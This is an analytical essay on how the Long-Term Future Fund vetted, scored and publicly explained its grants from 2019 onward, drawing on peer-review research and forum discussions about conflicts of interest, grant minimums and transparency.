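The Norwegian result that matters most for Baum's proposal is that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of a subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice more of the points on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Reviewers whose role was to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Hesselberg and colleagues concluded that time and effort reduce disagreement more dependably than expertise does. The fund was short of both time and expertise, and outside reviewers could have supplied some of each.

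Choosing more consistent reviewers would not have reduced disagreement much. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' stable habits, such as harshness or leniency. Most of it came from how individual reviewers responded to particular applications.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* suggests a more modest use for specialists. The 2016 study measured how often pairs of reviewers would place an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding cut-off. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and expertise made almost no difference. Part of the gap in agreement comes from the scoring scale, since the poorer applications covered a much wider range of scores. Still, the result fits earlier findings that reviewers agree more readily about weaknesses. A fund could reasonably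 ask specialists to look for serious mistakes and leave the choice among the remaining proposals to its managers.

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, or disagree because each has noticed a different real problem. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, pointed out that studies of agreement had usually compared scores without investigating the reasons for them. Funders most want to know whether reviewers can tell which research will succeed, but the evidence on this is limited. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, quotes a literature review that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (2021) cites another review, which found little evidence on the effects of grant peer review.

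There is better evidence of a bias against new ideas, which would matter for a fund that wants to support unusual theories. Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own area of expertise.

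That second result complicates Baum's argument. He had cited research suggesting that reviewers favour their own fields, which would hurt GCRI because its work crosses several. If specialists are harsher about work they know well, GCRI might have done worse with them than it did with Habryka. A fund that sent only some of its proposals to specialists would also be judging those proposals more harshly than the rest.

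### Funding people or projects

The fund often chose a person first and worried less about the project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) offers some support for this approach. It compares life scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The institute funds its investigators for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure, while the NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific goals. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the two groups to make them alike and compared how each group's output changed over time. The institute's investigators produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as otherwise expected. They also had more flops, as a funder practising hits-based giving should expect.

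The study supports the fund's approach less than it might seem to. The institute chose people with outstanding records through a demanding competition judged by expert scientists, while most of the fund's alignment grantees had short records or none. The institute also offered secure funding for several years, whereas a typical $30,000 grant from the fund might last a year. The study is a good reason to give proven researchers more freedom, but it is not evidence that anyone can identify promising unproven researchers by talking to them.

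### A field with few reviewers

Most of this research comes from biomedicine or from large councils that cover many established subjects. Medical researchers mostly agree on what a good experiment looks like, and a funder can find thousands of people qualified to judge one. In 2019, alignment theory had no comparable agreement about what good work looked like, and far fewer people were qualified to judge it.

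It is hard to say whether reviewers of alignment theory would have agreed more or less than reviewers in Norway, who disagreed least in mathematics and the natural sciences and most in the humanities. The gap was about 13% of the average, although the humanities result may only reflect how one council ran its panels. A conceptual alignment proposal often has a mathematical part and a part that is closer to philosophy. Reviewers could probably agree on whether Demski's proof worked, but they would have far more trouble agreeing on whether the result would help anyone build safer AI, the question that matters more to a donor.

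ALLFED, another unsuccessful applicant, plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe. It asked eight researchers on catastrophic risk to estimate how cost-effective its work was compared with work on AI safety. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly 10,000, and the most pessimistic researcher rated the two about equally cost-effective. The sample was tiny and ALLFED had an interest in the result, but a disagreement that large would matter more than anything a reviewer could say about the quality of a particular proposal.

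The small number of reviewers would have caused practical problems too. At 8 to 14 reviews each, the 13 alignment grants alone would have needed between 104 and 182 reports, and the applications that the managers turned down would have needed more. Many of the people able to write them would have been friends, colleagues or rivals of the applicants. Baum himself was offering to review proposals for the fund while seeking money from it. Large councils have the same difficulty, but they can usually find another reviewer.

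A smaller scheme, with one or two outside reports on each serious candidate, would still be possible. The reports would not produce a reliable ranking, but reviewers could catch a theorem that fails or a question answered years ago, and the applicant could respond to the reports before the managers voted.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Outside specialists are also less likely to share the applicants' view of the problem, an advantage that studies of agreement cannot measure. The managers did consult people about the alignment grants, but many of those people shared that view. MIRI, for example, recommended some of the theorists, and its researchers would also judge their results. If MIRI was wrong about which theories would help, its researchers would tend to approve of proposals based on the same mistake.

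Adding more judges with the same background does not solve the problem. Suppose all judges are equally error-prone and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they have read the same essays and learned from the same people. Averaging five judges reduces the variance of the error by 40%, but averaging a thousand reduces it by only about 50%, because averaging does not remove the error they share. The judges would also agree with one another quite often, which would look like reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly warn that very high agreement may mean reviewers are too alike to notice what the others miss.

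An ecologist reading Kunapuli's proposal would probably have made different mistakes. Ecologists may know little about AI, but one could have told Zhu whether ecosystems are as robust as Kunapuli believed, and whether anyone had already explained why. Academic fields also have shared errors, so it would be foolish to let the ecologist decide alone. The most useful pair of reviewers for such a proposal would be someone who knows the subject it borrows from and someone who knows alignment, preferably from outside the applicant's circle.

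The poor record of peer review, which defenders of the managers' approach sometimes cite, supports that approach only if the managers' judgement was better, and there is no evidence either way. Norwegian reviewers look unreliable because several of them scored each application and somebody compared the scores. The fund's managers published no individual scores, and nobody gave the same applications to a second committee to see whether it would pick the same thirteen people.

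## How applications were vetted, and whether it mattered to know the grantmakers

A fund manager who has worked with an applicant knows things about them that an application form won't show, but may also overrate friends and never get around to evaluating strangers. People who read about the April 2019 grants disagreed about whether this personal knowledge helped the managers choose better or only narrowed the range of people they funded.

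### Two ways of voting

The managers had about a month to review nearly 100 applications in that round. When a reader asked how they had decided, Habryka said they put the applications in a shared spreadsheet, with a column for each of the five managers and the two advisers, Beckstead and Vollmer. Everyone scored the applications from −5 to +5, working mostly alone and abstaining where they had a conflict of interest.

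The managers then held several video calls to discuss every application that at least one person liked. They agreed who would interview an applicant or contact a reference, and discussed the results on the next call. Between calls, Habryka talked to other managers one at a time about deeper disagreements, such as how much they should give to individuals. Many scores changed during this process. By the end, almost every grant had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

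Some managers were unhappy with this method, because adding up scores favours applications that nobody dislikes. This is a serious flaw in a fund that practises hits-based giving. Suppose five managers each give a workshop +1, for a total of 5. Two of them give a strange research proposal +5 and +4, but the others give it −2, −2 and −1, for a total of 4. The workshop ranks higher although nobody much wants it. Habryka thought something like this had happened, and that everyone considered many of the top-scoring applications vaguely good but nobody was excited about them.

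In the second half of the review, the managers tried another spreadsheet, in which each suggested grants for 15% and for 45% of the budget. Grants in a manager's 15% would go ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless another manager vetoed them. The managers then added up grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out.

If each of the five managers had a separate 15%, their discretionary grants could use up 75% of the budget. The remaining 25% would have to cover lists that together came to 225%, so the order in which the managers went through those lists would matter a great deal. Habryka did not explain that order, what happened when two managers named the same project, whether the advisers had shares, or whether anyone used a veto. If the budget was about the $923,150 that the managers recommended, 15% was about $138,000, enough for four grants of $30,000 but not for CFAR's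 $150,000.

The second method added one grant and dropped another, and the managers adopted it. The two methods could differ more on a fresh set of applications, because the managers had already spent weeks discussing these ones and changing their scores. A single manager could fund a project that four colleagues found dull, or stop one that everybody else loved.

The second method also made it more useful to know a manager. A successful applicant usually had two strong supporters under the scoring method, but one could be enough under the second, and an applicant who didn't know any of the managers might have none.

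### Good plans from strangers

The managers recommended 23 grants, and roughly three-quarters of the applicants got nothing. When a reader asked why, Habryka first said that some plans seemed good but he could not assess the applicant without spending time he did not have. He thought this probably explained why so many grants went to people the managers had dealt with before. He had also turned down plans when applicants had overlooked a way the project might do harm and explaining the danger would have taken too long. Other applications were hard to understand, had little to do with effective altruism, or came from people whose earlier work he did not think good enough.

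The reader found the first reason understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker or knowing one was not a key part of getting a grant. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with the grantees in about 6 of the 14 grants he had written up, which means he had dealt directly with those in about 8 (57%). He did not give the same figure for the applicants he rejected, so it is not possible to tell from this whether such contact helped.

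Habryka said that recommendations from people he trusted mattered more, as did good judgement in public discussions. For example, the economist Tyler Cowen, who runs a grant programme called Emergent Ventures, had recommended one applicant. Habryka had been in contact with Cowen only once, by email, but respected his writing and his record as a funder. He counted the recommendation in the applicant's favour, but gave it less weight because he did not know how readily Cowen recommended people. Applicants therefore did not need to know a manager, but it helped a lot to know somebody whose opinion the managers could interpret.

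One commenter suspected that grantmakers prefer to get to know people at parties because it is more fun than evaluating applications. Habryka answered that he hardly went to parties and knew most people in the field from working on problems with them. He thought a few hours of joint work revealed much more about a person than an interview, where the applicant tries to look good and the interviewer tries to see past it. He is probably right about that, but most of the people who had worked with him were already part of the community.

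Even a manager with no favourites will tend to fund strangers less often than people they know. Suppose 100 applicants known to the managers and 100 strangers follow the same bell curve of quality, and about 31 in each group are good enough to fund, which puts the bar half a standard deviation above the average. The managers' impressions correlate at 0.8 with true quality for people they know, but only at 0.4 for strangers. Sensible managers will give less weight to a good impression of a stranger, so they will fund about 27 of the people they know and 11 of the strangers, leaving at least 20 of the 31 good strangers without a grant.

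The correlations are invented, but the example shows how both sides could be right. Personal knowledge helps managers choose among the people they know, but it also narrows the set of grantees. The skew that Habryka admitted suggests that the fund was missing good people whom a closer look would have found, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

Some people the fund managers didn't know never applied. In an August 2019 discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a reader named five people, including John Wentworth, whose online writing about AI safety the reader would have liked to fund. Habryka, too, was most excited about people who discussed alignment online, but few of them had applied. Some of the fund's grantees had come through Alex Zhu, who had networked a lot with people interested in alignment.

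One of the five replied that the fund had declined a low-effort application they made in the previous round. They had no references because they did not know many researchers. They guessed that people who post their ideas online may do so partly because they have no colleagues to discuss them with, and therefore also have few references. The fund paid Wentworth that November. The person who replied is not on the November list, but may not have applied again.

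Another commenter, Jan, thought that the people one meets at private research retreats, or on visits to places like MIRI, were better on average than those who post on LessWrong, but he gave no data. Even if he was right, public writing has an advantage for a fund short of time, because any manager can read it without an introduction.

References can also work against applicants whose criticism has annoyed the people the fund's managers consult. Habryka raised a similar worry when a commenter suggested that the EA Hotel vet its guests more carefully. He thought a high bar might make people less willing to criticise important people and institutions, since they could no longer count on the hotel as a safety net.

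### A grant to a housemate

Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 in April 2019, lived in the same group house as Habryka. In EA Funds' account of the round, Habryka disclosed this and said that the committee had made the grant mainly on his recommendation. He added that he had not seen concrete evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence that an outsider could check, and that this combination made him more hesitant than usual.

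Habryka went ahead with the grant because he and others thought Flexman could become a strong researcher across many subjects, and John Salvatier had strongly recommended him. Salvatier was working on ways for experts in one field to pass on their skills to people in another, and had asked for money to hire Flexman. Habryka decided to pay Flexman directly so that he could move to other research if the collaboration did not work out.

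Sharing a house with someone is a good way to learn how they think and whether they finish things, but it also makes turning them down unpleasant. Salvatier's opinion was useful but not neutral, since he wanted Flexman's help. When a reader asked about Flexman's earlier work, Habryka mentioned research at Brown University, a small hedge fund that Flexman had managed profitably, and good scores in forecasting tournaments. The original write-up should have included the tournament scores, since an outsider might be able to check them.

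The managers had no firm rule for conflicts of interest. Habryka explained in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* that a manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, left a comment in the spreadsheet. The other managers then decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw from voting. Up to then, they had always agreed with that manager's own view. If the vote of somebody with a possible conflict had affected the outcome, the managers described the tie in the write-up, and sometimes a second manager added an assessment. CEA was drafting a stricter policy, but it mainly covered grants to managers' own organisations and closely related ones.

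Habryka was open about being Flexman's housemate, and any of his colleagues could have vetoed the grant. It would still have been better for another manager to interview Flexman and write up the reasons for the grant. That might have taken a few hours, and donors would not have had to rely on a housemate's judgement.

### How long it takes to check a stranger

Habryka estimated that the managers need at least another 5 hours, and often 10, to assess an application when the plan requires real skill and they know nothing else about the applicant. In that time they have to contact the applicant, hold interviews, collect references and think the case through. He expected that if they skipped this, the average grant would do more harm than good.

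Checking 100 strangers would therefore take 500 to 1,000 hours. Habryka put the extra work at 250 to 500 hours, which is correct if the managers first reject half of the applications. He then said that rejecting about 50 early might halve the work, so he seems to have counted this saving twice. He concluded that the work would occupy about two people full-time for the month, which fits the estimate of 250 to 500 hours.

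He estimated that the round had already taken about 80 hours of the board's time. If that is the total for all five managers, it comes to 48 minutes per application. Spending five hours on each of the 23 successful applications alone would have taken 115 hours. Either the 80 hours leave out much of the investigation, or the managers relied heavily on what they already knew.

Habryka's estimate also assumed an anonymous process, in which the managers would have to treat every applicant as a stranger. But he said that someone on the team had at least an indirect connection to the large majority of applicants. If 30 of the 100 had no connection and the managers rejected half of those on a first reading, checking the other 15 would take 75 to 150 hours. That is a lot for volunteers, but much less than two people's work for a month.

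Some grants also need less checking than others. Habryka accepted a lighter check on Orpheus Lummis because the grant was small and unlikely to do harm, and much the same was true of grants to other people who wanted to study alone. The managers could have reserved the full 10 hours for projects that might hurt someone.

A reader thought it was reasonable to expect two people to work full-time for a month to give away nearly $1 million, and that if the fund could not find them, perhaps it should not distribute so much. Habryka replied that other funders had more money to give away per staff member, and that his team could assess grants more thoroughly per dollar than almost any of them. The table shows a check of this claim, based on his rough figures and the assumption that a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year.

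| Funder | Habryka's estimate | Dollars granted per hour of assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 15 to 20 people, at least $100 million a year | $2,500 to $3,300 or more |
| BERI | 2 people, $5 million a year | $1,250 |
| GiveWell | 10 people, $20 million a year | $1,000 |
| The fund, April 2019 | 80 hours, $923,150 recommended | $11,500 |
| The fund with 250 to 500 more hours | 330 to 580 hours, $923,150 recommended | $1,600 to $2,800 |

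On these figures, the fund spent much less time per dollar than the others. If Habryka meant 80 hours for each manager, the figure falls to about $2,300 per hour, close to Open Philanthropy's. But the fund's grants were mostly small, and a $30,000 grant to a stranger can take as long to check as a much larger one. The reader's request was modest, since the extra hours would have brought the fund's time per dollar close to that of its peers.

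### The $10,000 minimum

Habryka also turned down some applicants because they asked for less than the fund's $10,000 minimum. The fund had paid about $4,500 for a meeting in November 2018, but every grant in the three rounds of 2019 was at least $10,000. A reader pointed out that this minimum would encourage people to ask for more than they needed. Three of the thirteen alignment grants, to Lummis, Skalse and Collman, were for exactly $10,000, although that is also a natural round number to ask for.

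Habryka defended the minimum by estimating that CEA spent about $2,000 on processing each grant. He guessed that the work occupied one and a half people. Each could have earned $150,000 elsewhere, and CEA paid each of them $60,000, of which they lost 30% in tax. He added the lost earnings to the tax:

($150,000 + 0.3 × $60,000) × 1.5 = $252,000 a year

EA Funds made fewer than 100 grants a year, so the average cost per grant was at least $2,520. Habryka guessed that one additional grant would cost about half the average, or $1,000 to $2,000.

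A commenter with a professional interest in money transfers calculated that this implied 12 to 24 hours of staff time for each additional grant, which seemed too high for exchanging bank details, moving money, keeping accounts and correcting mistakes. Another commenter objected to counting the whole $150,000 as a loss, since an employee who earned that much elsewhere might donate only a tenth of it. On this view, the annual cost is ($15,000 + $60,000) × 1.5, or $112,500. At 100 grants a year, that is an average of $1,125 per grant, and about $560 for each additional grant. Habryka still preferred to count all the money that went to people in the movement, but agreed that his first figure had been too high.

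| Size of grant | Overhead at $2,000 a grant | Overhead at $560 a grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 200% | 56% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 11% |
| $10,000 | 20% | 6% |
| $30,000 | 7% | 2% |

Even the higher estimate does not justify a fixed minimum of $10,000. As another commenter argued, a grant is worth making if its benefit exceeds the grant plus the overhead. A $5,000 grant that does $50,000 worth of good easily passes, since its total cost is $7,000. The commenter suggested dropping the minimum and adding $2,000 to the cost of every application instead. Someone else worried that this would give the managers one more reason to prefer applicants who were easy to evaluate.

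The managers' limited time is a better argument for a minimum grant size. Their hours were scarcer than the money, and checking a stranger might take ten hours whether the grant was $3,000 or $30,000. But this is a reason to set a higher bar for small requests from strangers, not to refuse $5,000 to someone whose work a manager has already read.

### Paid staff, hidden names and scattered managers

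One reader proposed that the fund spend about 5% of its money on staff to answer questions, collect missing information from applicants, remove unsuitable applications and perhaps send short replies to rejected applicants. The fund paid out about $1.76 million in 2019, so 5% would have been $88,000, more than the $60,000 salary in Habryka's estimate. One full-time employee would have had more than 600 hours for each of the year's three rounds, enough to check every plausible applicant the grantmakers didn't know.

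The best remedy that readers suggested was to hire a part-time employee to do background research and interviews. Habryka liked the idea, but did not know who would manage the employee or whether the benefit would justify the salary. He also thought that very few people had a good record of judging such grants, and that nearly all of them had other full-time jobs. That is a reason to leave the decisions to the volunteers, but an employee could call references without being an expert judge of grants.

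Another reader suggested that if the managers had no time to assess applicants, they should judge the proposals blind. Anonymity would have stopped managers from favouring friends, but it suits some grants much better than others. A blind reader could judge Demski's argument about decision theory, whereas much of the case for funding Stag Lynn's year of study depended on Lynn himself. The field was also so small that managers would have recognised Alex Turner from a proposal on attainable utility preservation.

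It would have been useful to hide applicants' names only while the managers decided which applications deserved 5 to 10 hours, and to reveal them before any interviews. Good plans would then have had the same chance of a closer look whether they came from friends or strangers. The outside experts Baum had proposed could have judged the technical content, but they would not have known any better than the managers whether a stranger was reliable.

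The commenter who had mentioned parties believed that at least three of the managers lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. He or she suggested spreading them out, perhaps even to somewhere cheap, so that people hoping for grants would follow them and need less money. Habryka corrected this, saying that he was the only one who lived in the Bay Area full-time. Fallshaw was in Australia, Toner was probably in Georgetown, Wage was mainly in Hong Kong and Zhu had no permanent home. He said that their separate networks were an explicit reason for choosing this team.

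Having managers in different countries must have helped the fund find projects in more places, but distance matters less in a field where people at a few institutions know most of the researchers. Fallshaw worked on MIRI's projects from Australia, and Zhu consulted MIRI researchers about several of the theorists. A manager in the Bay Area who knew nobody at MIRI might have added more variety than another manager abroad who knew people at MIRI.

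### How the fund judged individuals later

The fund later gave each application to one manager, called the principal investigator. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), this manager assessed the application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold had usually been between 2.0 and 2.5, but by 2023 it was 2.9.

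Under this system, an applicant the managers don't know at least has one manager who is responsible for the application. But averaging brings back the problem the managers tried to solve in April 2019. If the principal investigator gives a project +5 and two colleagues each give it +1, the average is 2.3 and the fund turns it down, while a project that all three score at +3 gets funded.

The fund also began to raise money for its running costs separately, so that everything donors gave to the fund itself went to grantees. This removed one objection to paying for staff but did not end the shortage of time. Asya Bergal, a later manager, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had not stayed fast and reliable as the numbers of applications and grants grew enormously. It eventually rejected about 40% of applications at a first sift, close to the half Habryka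 had imagined. There is no sign that it ever tried judging applications without seeing the applicants' names.

Managers combined general estimates with quick judgements when assessing individual researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) described one manager who made rough calculations for whole classes of grant, including grants to independent researchers, and mostly used rules of thumb for single cases. This saves a lot of time, but a manager cannot use the calculation for a class to choose between the researchers in it. Managers also differed over how long people should work alone. One thought it was hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case before paying for it long-term.

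The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* (2024) gave fictionalised versions of applications that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was for a six-month stipend to continue independent research on AI safety. The smallest amount was $6,000, so the fund seems to have dropped its old minimum.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which came out of the same team, uses a similar method. *Our grantmaking process*, an undated page, describes a lead assessor, a scoring threshold of 2.5 to 3, and further checks by other reviewers. It compares this approach to a venture capital firm's. The page also includes what funders might learn from a grant as part of the grant's value. That is a good reason to occasionally fund a stranger, because the managers learn more from trying someone new than from funding someone they already know well.

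## What publishing full reasons achieved and what it cost

Habryka thought that effective altruist funders told both successful and rejected applicants very little, usually because they had no time. In April 2019 he tried to do better. He began his write-ups by saying that for some of the grants there were arguments that were easier to defend in public, but that he would give the reasons that had actually persuaded him. He would also name his biggest doubts and explain the background beliefs that might help readers predict his later decisions. He apologised in advance because some of it would be hard to follow.

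No one else on the committee explained grants at the length Habryka did. Helen Toner wrote up one grant in two sentences. Matt Wage wrote up four, and used 40 words to explain giving Shahar Avin $40,000 for a research assistant and other expenses, saying that he thought well of Avin's past work and that several people he trusted had recommended the grant. Habryka's case for the $28,000 grant for novels took about 1,000 words. EA Funds attributed the differences in length to how much time each manager had.

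A short write-up can be enough if its author is available to answer questions. Wage had written that Ought was more short of staff than of money, so a reader asked why the fund was giving it $50,000 rather than about $15,000. Habryka, who had hardly been involved in that grant, suggested asking Wage. Habryka thought Wage would probably read the discussion but might not have time to reply, and Wage does not seem to have replied.

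### What readers could do with the reasons

One reader found the report more informative than a typical GiveWell report and said it had taught them what sort of project they could propose to the fund. Another thought public reasoning was especially useful because so few people in the movement could assess projects. Outsiders could learn from the write-ups what usually only insiders knew.

Publishing doubts also let people check them later. In April 2019 Habryka worried that Metaculus, a forecasting website, would struggle unless somebody worked on it full-time, and that it was competing with a richer rival, the Good Judgment Project. Metaculus had asked for $150,000, and he recommended $70,000. A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) quoted these doubts and explained why Habryka now felt better about the site. Metaculus had a full-time leader, and Habryka had come to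 prefer its questions and its way of entering forecasts to the rival's. The fund gave it another $65,000. Habryka was reviewing his own earlier judgment, but anyone could compare the two write-ups. In 2021 an outside evaluator made a similar check of some of the other 2019 grants.

Wage's 40 words on Avin are much harder to check, because Wage gave no doubts or predictions. A later reader could find out whether Avin hired an assistant, but couldn't tell whether anything happened that Wage hadn't expected.

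Some grantees added their own reports. The organisers of the biosecurity summit that the fund paid for in April later posted a retrospective in the discussion, so readers could see how they had used the money.

### Feedback for people who got nothing

Habryka offered applicants public feedback if they asked for it in the discussion, and promised detailed private feedback to about seven people he thought would find it particularly useful. When a reader asked for a list of the applicants who had come close, he refused to name anyone without permission, but suggested that a future application form could include a box for people who didn't mind being named.

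Habryka's feedback on four of the roughly 75 unsuccessful applicants appeared in the discussion. The four included Seth Baum's institute and Jeffrey Ladish, who had asked for money to spend five months studying whether a project to help civilisation recover from a collapse would be feasible. Habryka was more hesitant than enthusiastic, as he had not yet heard of a collapse that seemed likely and that anyone could usefully prepare for. After talking with Ladish and a former employee of ALLFED, the food-resilience group, he thought the subject deserved a closer look but not yet a whole organisation. He also listed questions whose answers could change his mind, such as whether a disaster that killed less than 90% of people could still cause a complete collapse.

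Ladish later reported that he had spent a couple of months on the subject. He thought civilisation could plausibly collapse in several ways in the next hundred years, with a probability above 1%. A reader had to ask whether he meant each of them or all of them together. He expected a full recovery from most of them within decades or a couple of centuries. He thought governments had the best opportunities to help, and he moved on to other risks because he lacked the skills or resources to work at that level. He also gave quick answers to Habryka's questions.

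This is the best example of what public feedback could do. Ladish had argued in his application that a strong case against the project would be valuable because it could stop others from wasting their time. Readers got a short version of that case, although Ladish was not among the fund's grantees in 2019. But he had planned the research before he heard from Habryka, so the feedback may only have given him a convenient place to report his findings.

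ALLFED's experience was more mixed. It had applied for money to study catastrophes that disable electricity, and its model gave more than 95% confidence that such work was more cost-effective than additional AI safety work. Habryka called ALLFED's work decent but doubted that the cause was as important as others he could fund. He thought the group should have been investigating whether food shortages were the main problem after a collapse instead of assuming they were. He also disliked its location in Alaska and its partly remote team, and mentioned "relatively bad experiences interacting with some parts of your team".

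ALLFED could answer most of this feedback. It explained how civilisation might fail to recover from a famine, pointed to its staff in London and Oxford, and said it was glad to have had the exchange in public. It could not answer the remark about its team because the remark gave no details. It asked Habryka to explain privately, and wondered publicly whether its commitment to neurodiversity had caused the trouble. Habryka had warned that he was writing this feedback faster and with less reflection than the rest. The complaint about unnamed team members needed that extra time most, and he should have sent it privately.

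In the fourth case, a fund manager changed his mind after sharing his criticism. Habryka told the founder of the EA Hotel, which offered cheap lodging in Blackpool, that the hotel had been too eager for publicity. The founder replied that *The Economist* had approached the hotel while he was away, that a reporter from *The Times* had turned up on the doorstep, and that he had since refused about 20 requests. Habryka posted his feedback with the founder's permission and noted that he now considered this criticism mostly false. The founder also posted his own reply. Habryka might have gone on believing the criticism if the fund had rejected the hotel without comment.

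Habryka also wrote that he would probably recommend a grant to the hotel in a later round, but the hotel does not appear among the fund's grants from August 2019, November 2019 or April 2020. One manager's friendly comments evidently did not reliably predict what the committee would do. Another applicant, who had asked for $12,375 to build a database of people working on threats to humanity's survival, got several promises of feedback over the following months but apparently no public answer.

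### What it cost

Nobody recorded how long the write-ups took. One manager had expected to spend three or four hours a week on the fund, rising to about 15 in four busy periods a year. The April post drew more than 180 comments. At five minutes each, reading them and answering where necessary would take 15 hours, as much time as the manager had expected to spend in a busy week. Many of Habryka's answers must have taken far longer than five minutes.

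A reader suggested paying somebody to answer questions about each round. Habryka was unpaid and thought money would make little difference to any of the managers except perhaps Zhu, because they had already given up better salaries to work on the movement's causes. The reader replied that answering donors currently depended on Habryka's goodwill, and that payment would make it a duty. Someone else pointed out that his successor might need the money, and later reports showed that this was right.

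Publishing full reasons also exposed applicants to ridicule. Habryka quoted at length from the application for the burnout project, in which the applicant hoped to become able to ride a bicycle and connected this to a disability. An anonymous commenter ridiculed riding a bicycle as a measure of success without mentioning the disability. Habryka had posted the list before CEA finished its checks, so the commenter was mocking the applicant for taking money that the fund never paid.

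Habryka could have avoided that without hiding any of his reasoning. He could have summarised the application, left out the personal goals, and waited for CEA's decision.

### The argument about the comments

A reader called Ben warned that the discussion was giving managers a reason to keep quiet. Habryka had to defend 14 detailed write-ups against trivial, uncharitable and sometimes rude comments, while managers who had written two sentences had little to defend. Ben asked people who valued openness, and who had not given to the fund, to be more charitable than usual, skip unimportant questions and make the rest easy to answer. Another reader believed that harsh comments about earlier managers had already made it hard to recruit new ones, and wanted critics to make suggestions for future grants and spend as much time on the grants they liked as on the ones they didn't.

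A third reader compared some of the critics to a parent who complains, when a grown child finally calls, that the child never calls. The reader predicted that the comments would make people less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to discuss those reasons afterwards. Grantees might also stop agreeing to public reports.

One prospective applicant argued that because grantmakers steered the movement, they needed to hear all criticism, even when it came in bad faith, and should learn not to find it painful. Another reader replied that the managers, with over 100 comments to read, already had plenty of bad criticism and were short of good criticism. Explaining why a grant is a bad idea helps much more than just expressing a feeling about it.

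Habryka mostly sided with the critics. He wanted the discussion to produce policies the fund could adopt, but he did not want to require every commenter to propose one, because a sound objection can be hard to turn into a rule. When a reader protested that people should filter their first reactions, he replied that critics should say what they had noticed, then how they felt about it, then what they took it to mean, and finally what they wanted done. They could stop at any step but should not skip straight to the last.

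Asking for manners seems reasonable, since a polite version of the remark about the bicycle would have told the managers just as much. Ben's request to skip unimportant questions is riskier, because critics can't always tell which questions matter. One reader's question about the $50,000 for Ought concerned a detail, but it exposed a gap in the published reasons.

### Shorter reports

The August 2019 report, the first after the argument, still explained many grants at length and included many of Habryka's doubts. The November report did not, which Habryka blamed on the discussions of the fund's scope, an internal restructuring and work on fundraising. He planned to publish fuller reasons in a few weeks.

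The longer reasons had not appeared by April 2020. Habryka blamed the pandemic, but added in the Long-Term Future Fund's report for that month that he had decided to spend less time on the fund because he was less excited about what more work on it could achieve. He hoped to explain why at some point. He gave himself about a 40% chance of writing longer reasons for that round or the next.

Other managers were writing more by then. Toner, who had covered one grant in two sentences a year earlier, wrote a few paragraphs about MIRI and admitted that it was hard to evaluate. Adam Gleave, who was on trial as a manager, recommended $55,000 for a test of how well language models predict human moral judgements, and warned that researchers might mistake a good score for a solution to the problem. Jonas Vollmer, one of the advisers, estimated a 35% chance that somebody would maintain a planned encyclopedia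 of effective altruism in the long run. Readers can take in that estimate in seconds and easily check it later, and Habryka's much longer write-ups of 2019 had rarely included anything like it.

The fund then began to explain its methods as well as its choices. After hearing from donors and applicants, it promised a document describing how it made grants and a public question session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). It announced the document with its November 2020 grants, and Habryka and the other managers took questions for four days in early December. The document and the session told applicants how the fund would treat them, but donors still needed reasons for particular grants to judge whether the methods worked.

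### Grants without a public report

By May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (2021) was showing its reports to grantees before publishing them. It could make a grant anonymously, or pass the request to a private donor who didn't need a public report. EA Funds made public reports optional for everyone sometime before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost a major source of money.

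Several people had said they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some worried about future employers, and others might need money for mental health care and not want that widely known. EA Funds thought funding more people was worth the loss of openness.

Donors objected, and one suggested publishing totals, such as $100,000 for mental health support in the last quarter, so that donors could see what they were paying for without anyone being named. EA Funds liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even the totals. Grantees seem to need that option only where a category is so small that readers could guess who was in it. After FTX's collapse, others asked why they should trust a fund that would not say where its money went.

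The interim head of EA Funds replied that it referred private grants to private funders so that ordinary donors did not pay for projects they could not see. He also said the funds mostly suited people who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. But a reader pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending funds like these to "most people", and most people cannot assess the managers. Morgan had complained in 2019 about a similar mismatch between what the funds did and how others advertised them.

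Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, had pushed for the change. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, posted in August 2023, she put the unreported share at 11% of the funding recommended between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund made about $9.1 million of grants in the year to March 2023. At that rate, about $1 million of those grants went unreported, more than the managers recommended in all of April 2019.

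Bergal had also stopped requiring detailed reports on public grants, because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She had hoped they would write about their grants anyway, but in hindsight thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. Given a choice between adding to the whole community's knowledge and making more good grants, she preferred to make more grants, but she accepted that others could reasonably disagree.

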